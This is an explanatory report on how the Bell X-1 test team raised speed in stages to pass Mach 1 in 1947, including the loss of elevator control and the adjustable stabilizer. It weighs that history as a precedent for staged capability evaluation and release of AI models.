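# The Bell X-1's Stepwise Speed Increases as a Precedent for Staged Capability Evaluation of AI Systems

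## The X-1 programme and the staged evaluation of AI models

The Bell X-1 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1940s. On 14 October 1947 Captain Charles "Chuck" Yeager, a US Air Force test pilot, flew it at 1.06 times the speed of sound over the Mojave Desert in California and became the first person to fly faster than sound. It was his ninth powered flight in the X-1, and all nine took place in under seven weeks. The test team raised the speed in steps and planned each flight from the results of the previous ones. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now work in a broadly similar way. They build a more capable model, test what it can do, and use the results to decide what safeguards it needs and who may use it. Whether the X-1's success is a reason for confidence in this approach depends on what happened in 1947 and which parts of it have a counterpart in AI.

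### Flight near the speed of sound

Engineers express speeds in this range as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels more slowly in colder air. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* reproduces a December 1948 *Collier's* article that gives the speed of sound as 761 miles an hour at sea level and 663 in the much colder air above 40,000 feet. Yeager's top speed of about 700 miles an hour was therefore supersonic at 43,000 feet but would have been only about Mach 0.92 at sea level. Pilots read an indicated Mach number from a cockpit gauge, and engineers calculate the true Mach number after the flight by correcting for instrument error, which could be significant on the X-1.

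Aerodynamic problems start well below Mach 1 because air speeds up as it passes over a wing. An aircraft flying at seven-tenths of the speed of sound may already have supersonic air over part of its surface. *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight*, by the Air Force historian Young (1997), puts the transonic region, in which air flows both slower and faster than sound over the same aircraft, at Mach 0.7 to 1.3. Shock waves form in this region. These are layers thinner than a sheet of paper across which air pressure and temperature jump almost at once. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs photographed one above a wing section in a wind tunnel at the Langley laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the civilian research agency that preceded NASA. Anderson explains that the shock made the air behind it separate from the surface, which cut the lift and sharply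 increased the drag.

High speed also made aircraft harder to control. The horizontal tail on most aircraft of the period had a fixed front part, the stabilizer, and a hinged rear part, the elevator, which the pilot used to raise or lower the nose. In November 1941 the Lockheed test pilot Ralph Virden put a P-38 fighter into a steep dive and lost the use of the elevator. Shock waves had formed on the wing and reduced its lift, which changed the angle at which air leaving the wing met the tail. This increased the tail's lift and pushed the nose further down. The dive steepened until the disturbed air tore the tail off, at an estimated 535 miles an hour by Young's account, and Virden died. He had lost control authority, which is how much a control can change an aircraft's motion at a given speed. The X-1 had a second source of control authority that Yeager needed near Mach 1, a stabilizer whose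 angle the pilot could change in flight.

Test crews call an aircraft's limits its flight envelope. SKYbrary's aviation-safety entry *Flight Envelope* (2025) defines the term by airspeed together with altitude or load factor, which is the load on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight. A new aircraft's envelope is the range in which test flights have shown it to be safe, and envelope expansion means widening that range in planned steps. When Bell Aircraft finished its own test flights in June 1947, the X-1's envelope extended to just over Mach 0.8.

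### Why engineers had to learn by flying

Designers normally collected data before building an aircraft. They could not do this for transonic flight, because the wind tunnels of the time were accurate only below about Mach 0.8 and above about Mach 1.2, where air moved through them smoothly. Between those speeds, the tunnels "choked". Shock waves formed on the model and bounced off the tunnel walls, so nobody could get a clean measurement of the flow around the model. Engineers did not fix the problem until the late 1940s, when they put slots in the tunnel walls. NASA's *Slotted Throat Wind Tunnel Design* explains that the slots reduce the reflection.

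The NACA tried several substitutes in the meantime. Its engineers dropped winged, bomb-like bodies from a B-29 bomber at 30,000 feet, fired wing models on rockets from the Virginia coast, and mounted small wings on top of the wing of a P-51 fighter. When the fighter dived to about Mach 0.81, the air over its wing became supersonic and flowed around the small wing. Anderson says this last method produced the most systematic transonic data assembled up to that time, but Young considers the substitutes as a whole of limited value given the size of the problem.

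The two historians also disagree about how close to Mach 1 wind tunnels could provide data by 1947. Anderson writes that no tunnel data existed beyond Mach 0.85. According to Young, work on the X-1's design had led Langley to new techniques that gave reliable data to about Mach 0.9 and fairly confident predictions of the flow over a wing to 0.93. Young's account is more specific and probably the better guide, but in both accounts the tunnels gave no reliable data just below Mach 1. This lack of data had already been a problem for Bell's designers. Two of them toured American research centres for advice, found little, and copied the shape of a .50-calibre bullet for the fuselage, because bullets were known to be stable at supersonic speeds.

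### Bell, the NACA and the Army Air Forces

The X-1 programme involved three organisations with different aims. The Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force in September 1947, paid for the aircraft, Bell built it, and the NACA supplied the instruments and analysed the data.

Bell's March 1945 contract covered three aircraft for about $4.3 million. The company had to show only that the X-1 was controllable and structurally sound up to Mach 0.8. It was short of money after the war and wanted to finish quickly. Its project engineer, Richard Frost, told the Army that Bell would use what happened on each flight to plan the next, but saw no need to delay a flight for detailed analysis of the recorded data. The company would rely on its pilot's reports for questions of control.

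The NACA wanted measurements. Stack had favoured a jet that would approach Mach 1 gradually, and he accepted a rocket only because the Army was paying. In June 1946 Walter Williams, who led the NACA's team at the test site, drew up a plan to raise the Mach number in increments "such as 0.83, 0.86, 0.89", with eight successful flights at each and perhaps 48 in all. Young points out that this detailed plan did not address exceeding the speed of sound.

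The Army Air Forces' first concern was whether flight beyond Mach 1 carried unacceptable risks. It needed to know soon, because by 1947 it had fighters in development that would come close to that speed. Ezra Kotcher, the engineer who began the project, had wanted a supersonic aircraft from the start. At a conference on 30 June and 1 July 1947, the Army and the NACA agreed to run two programmes side by side. An Army team would take the first aircraft, which had the thinner wing, to Mach 1.1 as quickly as possible with the NACA's technical help, while the NACA used the second for slower and more detailed research. Colonel Albert Boyd, who was in charge of the fast programme, brought no schedule of speeds to the meeting. The team would decide the speeds as it went, using the data and Yeager's recommendation after each flight.

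The Army's approach looked hasty to the NACA's engineers, according to NASA's *First Generation X-1* (2003). It was also much faster: the NACA pilot Herbert Hoover did not pass Mach 1 until 4 March 1948, almost five months after Yeager. The comparison is imperfect, because Hoover flew the aircraft with the thicker wing and already knew that supersonic flight was possible. More important for this report, both programmes increased speed in steps. They differed in the size of those steps and in how much data each team wanted before taking the next one.

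### The terms of staged AI evaluation

When developers finish training an AI model, they do not fully know what it can do. A capability evaluation tests the model for both useful and harmful abilities, and the testers help it do its best. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, they may give it software tools, carefully written prompts and extra training for the task. This help is called elicitation, and without it a low score might mean only that the testers had not tried hard enough. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes capability evaluations as one of several layers of risk management, alongside threat modelling and incident reporting.

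A test result has no effect until someone has decided how to respond to it. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to holding back. People often call these promises "if-then" commitments, because the developer promises to act if a model reaches the threshold. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, welcomed such commitments in a statement carried by PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, but added that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

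While a threshold is a level, a gate is a decision point that a model must pass before further training, use by the developer's own staff, or release. Release can also be staged, with the developer giving the model to successively larger groups of users and checking the results before each expansion. Testing can continue after the first gate. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may assess risks during development and again after deployment.

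OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company put a model for long-running tasks into limited internal use, saw kinds of failure its earlier evaluations had missed, paused access, and built new evaluations from what it learned.

### What the X-1 could be a precedent for

The question is whether the X-1 programme gives any reason to expect good results from raising the capability of AI models in steps, with an evaluation between steps. "Good results" could mean that this approach is safe, that it reveals problems in time, or only that it is better than raising capability all at once. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

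If stepwise testing is safe, teams that use it should rarely have serious accidents. Showing this would require counting successes and failures across many stepwise programmes, and one success is not enough. The X-1 family's own record also includes a serious accident. In November 1951 a bomber carried the third X-1 into the air and brought it back without releasing it, a cautious intermediate step to rehearse its first powered flight. According to NASA, the X-1 exploded back on the ground when the pilot, Joseph Cannon, pressurised the liquid-oxygen tank. The explosion and fire destroyed both aircraft, and Cannon spent nearly a year in hospital.

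Raising speed in steps might instead help by revealing problems in time to fix them. A single programme can be informative here because one can follow it flight by flight. For stepping to help in this way, a sign of trouble has to appear at a speed the aircraft survives, the team has to notice it and interpret it correctly, and a remedy has to be available. The loss of elevator control near Mach 1 is the obvious example, but the popular account needs two corrections. The elevator stopped working at an indicated Mach 0.94, and the true Mach number was well above that. The design had also provided for such a loss since 1944, so part of the credit belongs to the designers rather than to the steps. A well-documented case of this kind can show that stepping sometimes finds a problem in time, but not how often it does.

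Nobody tried jumping straight to high speed in an X-1, so there is no direct comparison to show that stepping is better, obvious as that may seem. The accidents of the period are poor substitutes because the flights differed from Yeager's in aircraft, altitude and purpose as well as in pace. Virden was diving a wartime fighter. The British pilot Geoffrey de Havilland, who died in September 1946 when a D.H. 108 jet broke up at Mach 0.875, was practising for a speed record at 7,500 feet, in air far denser than the X-1 met on its fast runs.

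Smaller steps also require more flights, and each X-1 flight repeated some dangers that were present at any speed, such as those from the propellants and the landing. Young estimates about a 50% chance that a research flight of this sort would go entirely to plan, with all the recording equipment working, so Williams's 48 successful flights might have required more than 100 missions. Whether smaller steps reduce the total risk depends on how much of the danger comes from going faster rather than from flying at all.

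Another option was not to send a pilot. In July 1946 Britain's director of scientific research for air announced that radio-controlled, rocket-driven models would do the high-speed work, because officials had "not the heart to ask pilots" to do it. The slotted wind tunnels were only a few years away. AI developers could similarly stay at the present level of capability until the tests improve. Showing that steps are better than jumps would not settle whether they should wait.

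## How the X-1's speed was raised from Mach 0.85 to 1.06

The NACA and the Army disagreed about when a step was finished. NACA engineers wanted thorough measurements at each speed, while the Army's team wanted only enough data to judge whether it was safe to go faster. Yeager passed Mach 1 by the Army's method, and the NACA never used its own plan to reach that speed. The X-1 is therefore not an example of passing Mach 1 in small, fully analysed increments.

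### The NACA's 48-flight plan

Williams's June 1946 plan had two phases. In the first, a pilot would raise the speed from Mach 0.83 in steps of about Mach 0.03, while instruments recorded the aircraft's stability, its response to the controls and the strain on its structure. The results would establish how fast the X-1 could safely go. In the second phase, the NACA would measure the air pressure across the wings and tail in much finer detail.

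At eight flights per speed, 48 flights would have covered six speeds. Young quotes only the first three. If the spacing stayed at 0.03, the sixth would have been Mach 0.98, just below the speed of sound. That would explain why the plan did not mention supersonic flight, although Williams may have thought it too early to plan for it.

In practice, the plan might have needed 100 or more missions, which Young estimated could have taken a year or more. Williams also wanted extra flights if the pilot had trouble with the controls. He thought the NACA would probably have to repeat the whole series, including tests below Mach 0.8, if the aircraft's configuration changed.

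When Henry Reid, who ran the Langley laboratory, sent the plan to NACA headquarters, he warned that it was tentative because the estimates behind it might be wrong by several hundred per cent. The NACA also had a specific reason for caution. Hartley Soulé, who managed its research-aircraft project at Langley, told the Army in the summer of 1947 that flight and wind-tunnel data indicated large changes in stability, control and vibration above Mach 0.85.

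### Bell's flights to Mach 0.8

Either programme would start from the speeds Bell had already reached. On the first powered flight, on 9 December 1946, Bell's test pilot, Chalmers "Slick" Goodlin, reached Mach 0.795, close to the Mach 0.8 in Bell's contract, with at most two of the rocket engine's four chambers burning. Later in the flight he lit all four, and a small fire burned some of the wiring and instruments.

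Bell made another 21 powered flights by June 1947, but the highest speed Young reports for them is Mach 0.828. Bell used these flights to trace faults in the engine and the fuel-pressure system and to load the aircraft to more than eight times its weight, which Goodlin did by pulling up hard. Bell needed 22 flights to make an aircraft reliable at a speed it had almost reached on the first, so the number of flights in a stepwise programme can be a poor guide to the number of steps.

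The NACA had instruments aboard throughout. In *General Handling-Qualities Results Obtained During Acceptance Flight Tests of the Bell XS-1* (XS-1 was the X-1's original designation), Williams, Forsyth and Brown judged the handling satisfactory up to about Mach 0.8. They also judged the airspeed system's error small enough to ignore, but the error became too large to ignore closer to Mach 1.

Williams and colleagues could not explain one of their results. At fairly high Mach numbers, small control movements set off a side-to-side oscillation that died away slowly, although calculations had put the aircraft well clear of any such instability. They suspected fuel sloshing in the tanks, so they had the pilot kick the rudder with different amounts of fuel aboard, but they found no evidence that the fuel made a difference. Neither organisation treated the oscillation as a reason to stop, and Yeager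 had flown at Mach 1.35 by January 1948, when the NACA still had no firm explanation.

### How the Army's team planned its flights

The Army's first draft plan, in April 1947, called for a much longer programme than the one that followed. The Flight Test Division borrowed heavily from a cautious proposal by Bell and estimated about 30 flights over nine months. Yeager would pass Mach 1 in steep climbs at high altitude, then make level runs at 70,000 feet and, in stages, down to 30,000. Even in this draft, the size of each speed increase depended on the pilot and on any difficulties he met above Mach 0.87. The Army had dropped this schedule by the time of its mid-1947 agreement with the NACA.

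Under that agreement, the NACA processed the data from both programmes. In *Supersonic Research Airplane XS-1, Report No. 1*, a collection of papers the Air Force (1948) prepared for the aircraft industry, Yeager described how his team planned its flights. The day before a flight, the NACA's engineers met the flight crew, asked for the data they most wanted and advised on what to expect at the next speed. The crew then decided how far to go. Williams wrote in the same report that each flight aimed for "as large an increase in Mach number as compatible with safety".

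The programmes were meant to run in parallel but hardly overlapped. The NACA made its first unpowered flight on 21 October 1947, a week after Yeager passed Mach 1, and its first powered flight on 16 December. Yeager's team had the NACA's engineers, wind-tunnel data and instruments, but it therefore had no results from a slower programme that had already explored the same speeds.

### Yeager's nine powered flights

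After three glides in early August, Yeager made nine powered flights between 29 August and 14 October. The speeds and findings in the table come mainly from Young, and several of the purposes come from Wade's online chronology *XS-1* (2001). The "increase" column compares each true Mach number with the last known one, starting from Bell's 0.828.

| Flight | Indicated Mach | True Mach | Increase | Purpose | Main finding |
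|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 29 August | not given | 0.85 (may be a gauge reading) | 0.02 | Get to know the aircraft under power | Flew well, but the telemetry failed |
| 2: 4 September | 0.865 | about 0.89 | 0.04 | Collect stability data at 0.80 to 0.85 | Light buffeting and a heavy right wing from 0.87; telemetry failed again |
| 3: 8 September | 0.88 | not known | not known | Repeat flight 2 for the missing data | More buffeting than predicted in hard turns; nose tended to rise |
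| 4: 10 September | not given | 0.91 | 0.02 | Explore the region around 0.90 | Cut short when flight instruments failed |
| 5: 12 September | not given | 0.92 | 0.01 | Check elevator and stabilizer | Severe buffeting at 0.92 |
| 6: 3 October | 0.88 | about 0.92 | 0 | Check controls with a faster stabilizer motor | Stabilizer moved too far, too quickly |
| 7: 8 October | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.025 | Calibrate the airspeed system | Buffeting eased; full elevator could not stall the aircraft |
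| 8: 10 October | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.052 | Investigate stability and control | Elevator control lost |
| 9: 14 October | off the scale | 1.06 | 0.063 | Test control by the stabilizer at higher speed | Supersonic for about 20 seconds |

The largest increase came last, and the second largest came just before it. After the first flight, at Mach 0.85, Yeager took six more flights to reach Mach 0.945, an average gain of about 0.016 a flight. He then gained 0.115 in two flights, more than half of the total increase from 0.85 to 1.06. At the temperatures above 40,000 feet, the final increase was about 42 miles an hour, and the increase on 12 September was about seven.

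Some of these figures are uncertain. Yeager's account in the Air Force report gives Mach 0.94 for the first flight with the new motor, while Young gives about 0.92. Yeager seems to combine several October flights, so Young's flight-by-flight account is probably more reliable. The true speed on 8 September is also missing. The gauge showed 0.88 that day, as it did on 3 October, when the true speed was about 0.92. If the error was similar on both days, Yeager had already reached about 0.92 in early September, and the next two flights did not raise his top speed.

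Williams put the accuracy of the airspeed calibration above Mach 1 at plus or minus 0.04. The last increase could therefore have been as small as about 0.02, so it may not have been the largest. But even if Yeager reached only Mach 1.02 on 14 October, he gained 0.075 over the last two flights, more than twice as much per flight as before.

The pattern matters because the team took small steps while it could compare the results with its best predictions, and began taking larger ones at about the speed where those predictions ended. Before the high-speed flights, the NACA had tested models of the X-1 in an 8-foot wind tunnel and on the wing of a diving aircraft. According to Williams in the Air Force report, these tests correctly predicted the general pattern of changes in balance up to about Mach 0.94. Beyond that speed, the aircraft went through further changes that nobody had expected, and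 the one near Mach 1 was much larger than any before it.

According to Yeager, small increments kept the early flights safe, and the programme sped up as the team became more familiar with the aircraft. That familiarity was a good reason to trust the engine, the launch procedure and the pilot, but a weaker reason to expect the air to behave the same at Mach 1 as at Mach 0.92.

However, the team does not seem to have chosen to take its biggest risks at the end. On the gauge, the increase of 10 October was only 0.015, from Mach 0.925 to 0.94, and the engineers did not learn how large it had really been until they corrected the data. For 14 October, the NACA had advised an indicated limit of Mach 0.96, another small increase, unless Yeager was certain he could safely exceed it.

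Yeager passed through every intermediate speed as he accelerated, and on 14 October he tried the stabilizer at indicated Mach 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92 before going faster. The increases in the table measure only how much faster he flew each time before engineers could examine the records.

The two programmes' speed increments also differed less than the Army's reputation for haste suggests. The NACA planned increments of Mach 0.03. Until 8 October, Yeager exceeded that only once, on 4 September, and his average increment was about half as large. The Army's main cut was to the number of flights at each speed, from eight to one or two.

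### What the team checked between flights

The team looked mainly at buffeting, changes in trim, and the aircraft's response to the controls. Buffeting is the shaking that occurs when shock waves disturb the air around an aircraft. Trim is the balance that keeps the aircraft level, and when it changes, the nose starts to rise or drop unless the pilot moves a control.

Buffeting, trim and elevator effectiveness changed in different ways as speed increased. By Yeager's account, in true Mach numbers, light buffeting began at 0.87, became quite severe around 0.92, faded quickly at about 0.95 and was gone by 0.96. The nose tended to drop starting at 0.87, rise starting at about 0.90 and drop again at 0.94. The elevator kept getting less effective as speed increased.

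The team could not have followed all this from the pilot's observations alone. Up to Mach 0.87 Yeager noticed very little change in trim, partly because the forces on the control wheel were light. Descriptions were also imprecise. Yeager called the buffeting quite severe, while Williams called it "very mild" in his conclusions to the same Air Force report. Yeager may have been comparing it with the previous flight and Williams with what engineers had feared, but neither phrase would have helped much in choosing the next speed.

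To measure the elevator's effectiveness, Yeager flew through the same range of speeds with the stabilizer set first at about 1 degree and then at 2.2 degrees, while instruments recorded the elevator angle he needed to stay level. A less effective elevator has to move further to offset the same change in the stabilizer, so the engineers could work out the loss of effectiveness from the widening gap between the two sets of elevator angles. The elevator's effectiveness fell by more than half between Mach 0.70 and 0.87.

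This measurement of the loss at Mach 0.87 probably came late, perhaps only after the X-1 had flown well past that speed. The description fits the flight of 3 October, which included two runs at different stabilizer settings, and Yeager had already reached Mach 0.92 three weeks earlier.

Yeager also often made a turn at about 3 g (three times the normal load) at the top speed of an X-1 run to get an idea of what to expect on the next flight. In the P-84, an earlier jet fighter, he had found that such a turn at Mach 0.76 produced the same shaking and pitching as straight flight at Mach 0.82. A wing has to produce more lift in a hard turn, so the air over its upper surface moves faster and shock waves form at a lower flight speed. The turns gave him some warning of problems but not the exact speed at which they would occur in straight flight, because nobody had shown that the P-84's difference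 of Mach 0.06 would be the same for the X-1.

### The flight the team repeated

The checks slowed the programme most clearly in its second week. On the first flight, the telemetry, which sent readings to the ground by radio, had failed, and the film that recorded the instrument panel was overexposed. The NACA asked Yeager to keep the second flight between Mach 0.80 and 0.85 so that it could collect the missing stability data. He held 0.84 for about a minute with no buffeting or change in trim, then lit a second rocket chamber as planned and quickly reached an indicated 0.865. The aircraft remained fully controllable. But the telemetry had failed again, so he had to repeat much the same profile on 8 September.

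Recorders aboard the aircraft still stored airspeed and altitude when the radio link failed, which is presumably how the engineers could correct the top speed to Mach 0.89. But in the instrument set that the Air Force report describes, the aircraft at first sent the positions of the elevator, stabilizer and ailerons only by radio. The team later added recorders for elevator position and acceleration. Bell's test flights had both recorded and transmitted most of these quantities, partly so that the data would survive if the aircraft was lost. The accelerated programme had saved time by fitting fewer instruments, but it lost some of that time because of the radio failure.

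During the repeat, Yeager thought that the buffeting in a 2.5 g manoeuvre at an indicated Mach 0.88 was normal and that he had good control. But the telemetry showed heavier buffeting above 2 g than the engineers had predicted, and showed that the nose was starting to rise where it had previously dropped. Young writes that nobody was sure whether this was a change that a pilot could easily correct or the start of rapid swings up and down that would throw the aircraft out of control. Everyone agreed that Yeager should spend the next two flights around Mach 0.90.

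Here the stepwise method worked as its supporters would want. Although the pilot thought the flight had gone well, the team flew again to get the missing data, and the results changed what it did next. The extra manoeuvre helped, since a repeat without it might have shown less. But under Bell's policy of not delaying flights to collect data, the team might have gone straight on to a higher speed.

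The rule was to collect the important data before going much faster, but the team left many questions unanswered when they seemed unlikely to endanger the next flight. For example, Yeager noticed at Mach 0.87 that the right wing was heavy. He corrected for it with the ailerons and suspected that scuffing on the wing's surface was the cause, but the problem was still there at Mach 1.3.

### The faster stabilizer motor

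After the flight of 12 September, the team made its main change to the aircraft, replacing the motor that tilted the stabilizer at one degree a second with one that tilted it at three. The engineers had compared the flight results with the model tests and decided that the original motor might be too slow for the trim changes they expected at higher speeds. The work and related delays kept the X-1 on the ground for three weeks, almost half the time between Yeager's first and ninth powered flights.

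The new motor caused trouble as soon as Yeager used it between speed runs. On 3 October, after a first run, he slowed to an indicated Mach 0.82 and reset the stabilizer for the next. The stabilizer moved so fast that it overshot his intended setting by half a degree. The nose dropped sharply, and the aircraft was briefly under about minus 4 g, a force four times its weight in the opposite direction to normal. This disturbed the flow of propellant, and the pressure in the engine fell. Yeager shut down the one chamber still burning, corrected the stabilizer, relit two chambers and continued the flight.

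The faster motor moved the stabilizer at three degrees a second, so it could overshoot by half a degree in one-sixth of a second, less time than most people need to react. The old motor would have moved it only about 0.17 degrees too far in the same time. The faster motor gave Yeager more control authority in an emergency but made an ordinary adjustment much easier to overdo.

Yeager was well inside the range of speeds he had already explored when this happened. The new danger came from the change to the aircraft, not from the next increase in speed. Williams had expected to repeat the whole series of tests after such a change, and the accelerated team did a much smaller version. By Young's figures, the first flight with the new motor went no faster than the last flight with the old one, so Yeager did not face an unfamiliar motor and an unfamiliar speed at once. It is unclear whether the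 team planned it that way.

On 8 October the stabilizer again moved very quickly during the climb, and the aircraft again briefly went into negative acceleration. The team kept the faster motor but changed how Yeager used it. After a ground test on 10 October, they settled on moving the stabilizer a quarter to a third of a degree at a time, which took about a tenth of a second at the new rate.

It is hard to say whether the faster stabilizer motor was worth installing. The engineers had prepared for changes in trim too rapid for the old motor to keep up with. On 14 October Yeager moved the stabilizer only in small steps, each of which would have taken the old motor no more than a third of a second. The flights did not show that he needed the extra speed, but it might have helped if the trim had changed more rapidly, and the team could not have known beforehand whether that would happen.

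### The NACA's own approach to Mach 1

The NACA did not follow the 1946 plan to Mach 1 when it began flying its own X-1. Wade lists eight powered flights between 16 December 1947 and 23 January 1948, none recorded above Mach 0.84. The next three reached Mach 0.925, 0.943 and 1.065. Wade dates the last of these, flown by Herbert Hoover, to 10 March 1948, six days after the date NASA gives for Hoover's first supersonic flight. The final increase was about Mach 0.12, roughly twice Yeager's, but the exact figures should be treated with caution because Wade mixes indicated and true values for some of Yeager's flights.

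The NACA had wanted eight flights at every Mach increment of 0.03, but it reached supersonic speed on its eleventh powered flight, after a larger final step than the Army's. By then it had the records from Yeager's flights up to Mach 1.35 and much less reason to approach Mach 1 slowly. Bell's chief engineer, Robert Stanley, had suggested dividing the work this way in March 1947, when he was trying to win the high-speed flights for his company. He argued that one aircraft should find the limits quickly and that the NACA could then follow with its detailed research.

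## The loss of elevator control near Mach 1

On 10 October 1947, at an indicated Mach 0.94, Yeager pulled back on the control wheel and the X-1 did not respond. Four days later he flew faster than sound. The team solved the problem quickly because the aircraft already had a second way to raise and lower its nose, which NACA engineers had asked for almost three years earlier. How much credit stepwise testing deserves depends on how much the flights revealed that the designers had not foreseen.

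### How a shock wave disabled the elevator

When the pilot pulls back, the elevator tilts up and pushes the tail down, which raises the nose. At ordinary speeds, the change in pressure also spreads forward through the air at the speed of sound and alters the flow over the stabilizer. Much of the extra force on the tail therefore comes from the stabilizer, even though only the elevator has moved.

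Near Mach 1, the air over the tail becomes supersonic. Yeager said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that a shock wave formed at the thickest part of the stabilizer at about Mach 0.88 on his gauge, moved back as he flew faster, and reached the elevator's hinge at 0.94. Pressure changes cannot travel forward through supersonic air, so the elevator no longer had any effect on the stabilizer in front of it and could act only on the disturbed air behind the shock. The elevator was also small. *Results Obtained During Accelerated Transonic Tests of the Bell XS-1 Airplane* (Drake, McLaughlin and Goodman) gives its area as 5.2 square feet, a fifth of the whole horizontal tail. Tilting the stabilizer still worked because it changed the angle of the entire surface, including the part ahead of the shock.

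Yeager's sequence explains the final loss of elevator control better than it explains the earlier decline. The elevator had already lost about half its effectiveness by a true Mach 0.87, when, according to his figures, no shock wave had yet formed on the stabilizer.

The best measurements came in 1948, mostly from the NACA's X-1, which had a thicker wing and tail than the Air Force's. Hubert Drake reported in the NACA's *Air Force–NACA Conference on XS-1 Flight Research* (1948) that the elevator's effectiveness fell by about 75% between a true Mach 0.78 and 0.99, then rose again. At Mach 0.99 the pilot moved the elevator through three-quarters of its travel and thought the aircraft had not responded, although the instruments recorded a change of about 0.7 g.

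The stabilizer, the X-1's backup for pitch control, also weakened near Mach 1, though less than the elevator. At Mach 0.99 it had about 35% of the effect it had at Mach 0.82. Drake's 75% loss for the elevator is relative to the stabilizer, so it understates the elevator's full loss. Keeping a quarter of its effect relative to a stabilizer at 35% would leave the elevator with roughly a tenth of its earlier effect. This estimate is crude because the figures start from slightly different speeds and the value at Mach 0.99 comes from a single manoeuvre. The wing's lift also acted further back near Mach 1, which made the aircraft more stable and therefore harder to pitch with either control.

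### The flights of 8 and 10 October

Yeager had a partial warning two days before he lost elevator control. On 8 October, at an indicated Mach 0.88 and 40,000 feet, he tried to stall the aircraft by pulling up hard until the wing could produce no more lift. Pulling the wheel all the way back was not enough, and Young quotes his report that "it was impossible to achieve a stall". He had managed a similar manoeuvre at the same gauge reading a month earlier, but the stabilizer setting may have differed between the two flights, so the comparison does not show how much the elevator had weakened.

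On the next flight, at an indicated Mach 0.94, Yeager pulled back on the wheel again, with almost no effect. He recalled that it felt as though its cables had snapped. The aircraft remained steady, so he shut down the engine, jettisoned the remaining fuel and glided down to land. The NACA's analysis found the shock wave at the elevator's hinge.

Yeager's memoir dates the loss to 8 October and says he tested the stabilizer at Mach 0.94 on a separate flight before the supersonic one. Young prefers 10 October because three documents from the time support it: Yeager's flight report, a letter Yeager wrote to a friend that night, and a message drafted by Ridley, the Army team's engineer. The letter also counts against the separate test flight. In it, Yeager wrote that he was sure the stabilizer would be effective but had "never changed it [at] that high a Mach No.", and his next powered flight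 was the supersonic one.

The difference matters for judging the team's method. In the memoir, the team proved the remedy at the speed where the elevator had failed, and planned to go faster only after Yeager had landed. The documents suggest that he tried the remedy while speeding up on the next flight and continued to Mach 1. That was still a form of stepwise testing, but the engineers had no chance to examine the results before he reached Mach 1.

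### What engineers had foreseen

Calling the loss of elevator control unanticipated oversimplifies it. Engineers can foresee a type of failure without knowing at what speed it will happen, and they can know both without having a tested procedure for handling it.

The X-1 team had good reason to expect some loss of pitch control. Virden's fatal dive in November 1941 had shown that a pilot could be unable to pull out at high speed. According to This Day in Aviation's *4 November 1941*, his P-38 already had small tabs on the elevator to help with this. Lockheed later fitted flaps under the wing, which helped by preserving some of its lift.

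The P-38's problem differed from the X-1's. *The Problem of Longitudinal Stability and Control at High Speeds* (Hood and Allen, 1943) traces it mainly to the wing, where shock waves made the aircraft too stable for the elevator to overcome. In wind-tunnel tests, the elevator kept its full power up to Mach 0.725, the highest speed tested. The cause of Virden's structural failure is also uncertain. Young notes that the tail may have broken because Virden tried to pull out in the denser air lower down. The accident was a warning about control at high speed, but it did not show that an elevator would stop working.

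Hood and Allen had evidence closer to the X-1's case. In tests of a B-29 bomber model with an unusually thick tail, the air over the tail became supersonic and the elevator lost effectiveness. Hood and Allen also listed an adjustable stabilizer as a remedy when an elevator was inadequate. Wind-tunnel tests supported this remedy up to Mach 0.74. Hood and Allen expected it to work at least until the air over the tail reached the speed of sound, but wrote that the upper limit "is not known". The X-1 would need its stabilizer beyond the range in which they expected the remedy to work.

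In December 1944, at a conference at Langley, Stack and his NACA colleague Robert Gilruth made the adjustable stabilizer part of the X-1's design. They also wanted the tail to be thinner than the wing, so that shock waves would affect it later, and mounted high on the fin to keep it out of the wing's wake. The pilot would use the elevator at ordinary speeds and could tilt the whole stabilizer in the transonic region. In the Air Force report of January 1948, Bell's engineers gave a more general purpose, writing that they had made the stabilizer rapidly adjustable to cope with large changes of trim. Yeager, in his memoir, credits Bell with expecting shock waves to make the elevator ineffective. Bell may have had both purposes in mind, but in either case the designers had provided for the loss of the elevator, because a stabilizer that can correct large trim changes can also stand in for it.

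The X-1 team had only a rough idea of the speed at which the elevator would lose its effectiveness. The NACA engineer Axel Mattson tested a model of the X-1 in a wind tunnel at Langley in 1947, but reliable tunnel data ended at about Mach 0.9. The flights showed effectiveness falling as speed rose. If the elevator lost half its effectiveness between Mach 0.70 and 0.87, a straight line through those points would reach zero at about Mach 1.04. A severe loss just below Mach 1 was therefore a reasonable guess, but only a guess, because the trends in buffeting and trim had already reversed as speed rose, and the trend in elevator effectiveness might have reversed too. It eventually did, but only above Mach 0.99.

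Nobody had tried to control the X-1 near Mach 1 with the stabilizer alone. The team had checked the stabilizer's effectiveness on earlier flights, and its setting had affected how fast Yeager could go. At one setting, the force on the wheel and its position made him unwilling to exceed Mach 0.88, while at 2.2 degrees he continued to Mach 0.92. But on those flights he had set the stabilizer and then flown with the elevator. According to Young, he had changed the stabilizer's angle only at lower speeds, mostly while climbing after launch.

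Yeager later called the moving tail one of the programme's most important discoveries, although the idea was not new and the X-1 had carried the mechanism from the start. The flights showed when the pilot would need it, how to use it, and that it worked at speeds no wind tunnel could test. Increasing speed in steps helped with all of this, but if the designers had not included the moving tail, the same flights would have revealed the loss of elevator control with no remedy available.

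### Ridley's remedy and its trials

In Yeager's account, Colonel Boyd thought the programme could go no further, and everyone except Ridley seemed to agree. Ridley proposed that Yeager stop relying on the elevator at high speed and control the nose with very small movements of the stabilizer.

Yeager recalled the team's "what if" questions about the remedy. If the air was too turbulent for the motor to move the stabilizer, he would be no worse off than on the flight where he had lost the elevator. But the remedy could also create new dangers. The motor might stick with the stabilizer at a bad angle, or the air might tear the tail off while the stabilizer was moving.

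The ground test that afternoon showed that the motor could make adjustments of a quarter to a third of a degree, which the team thought would probably be enough. The test could not show whether the motor and tail would withstand the forces near Mach 1.

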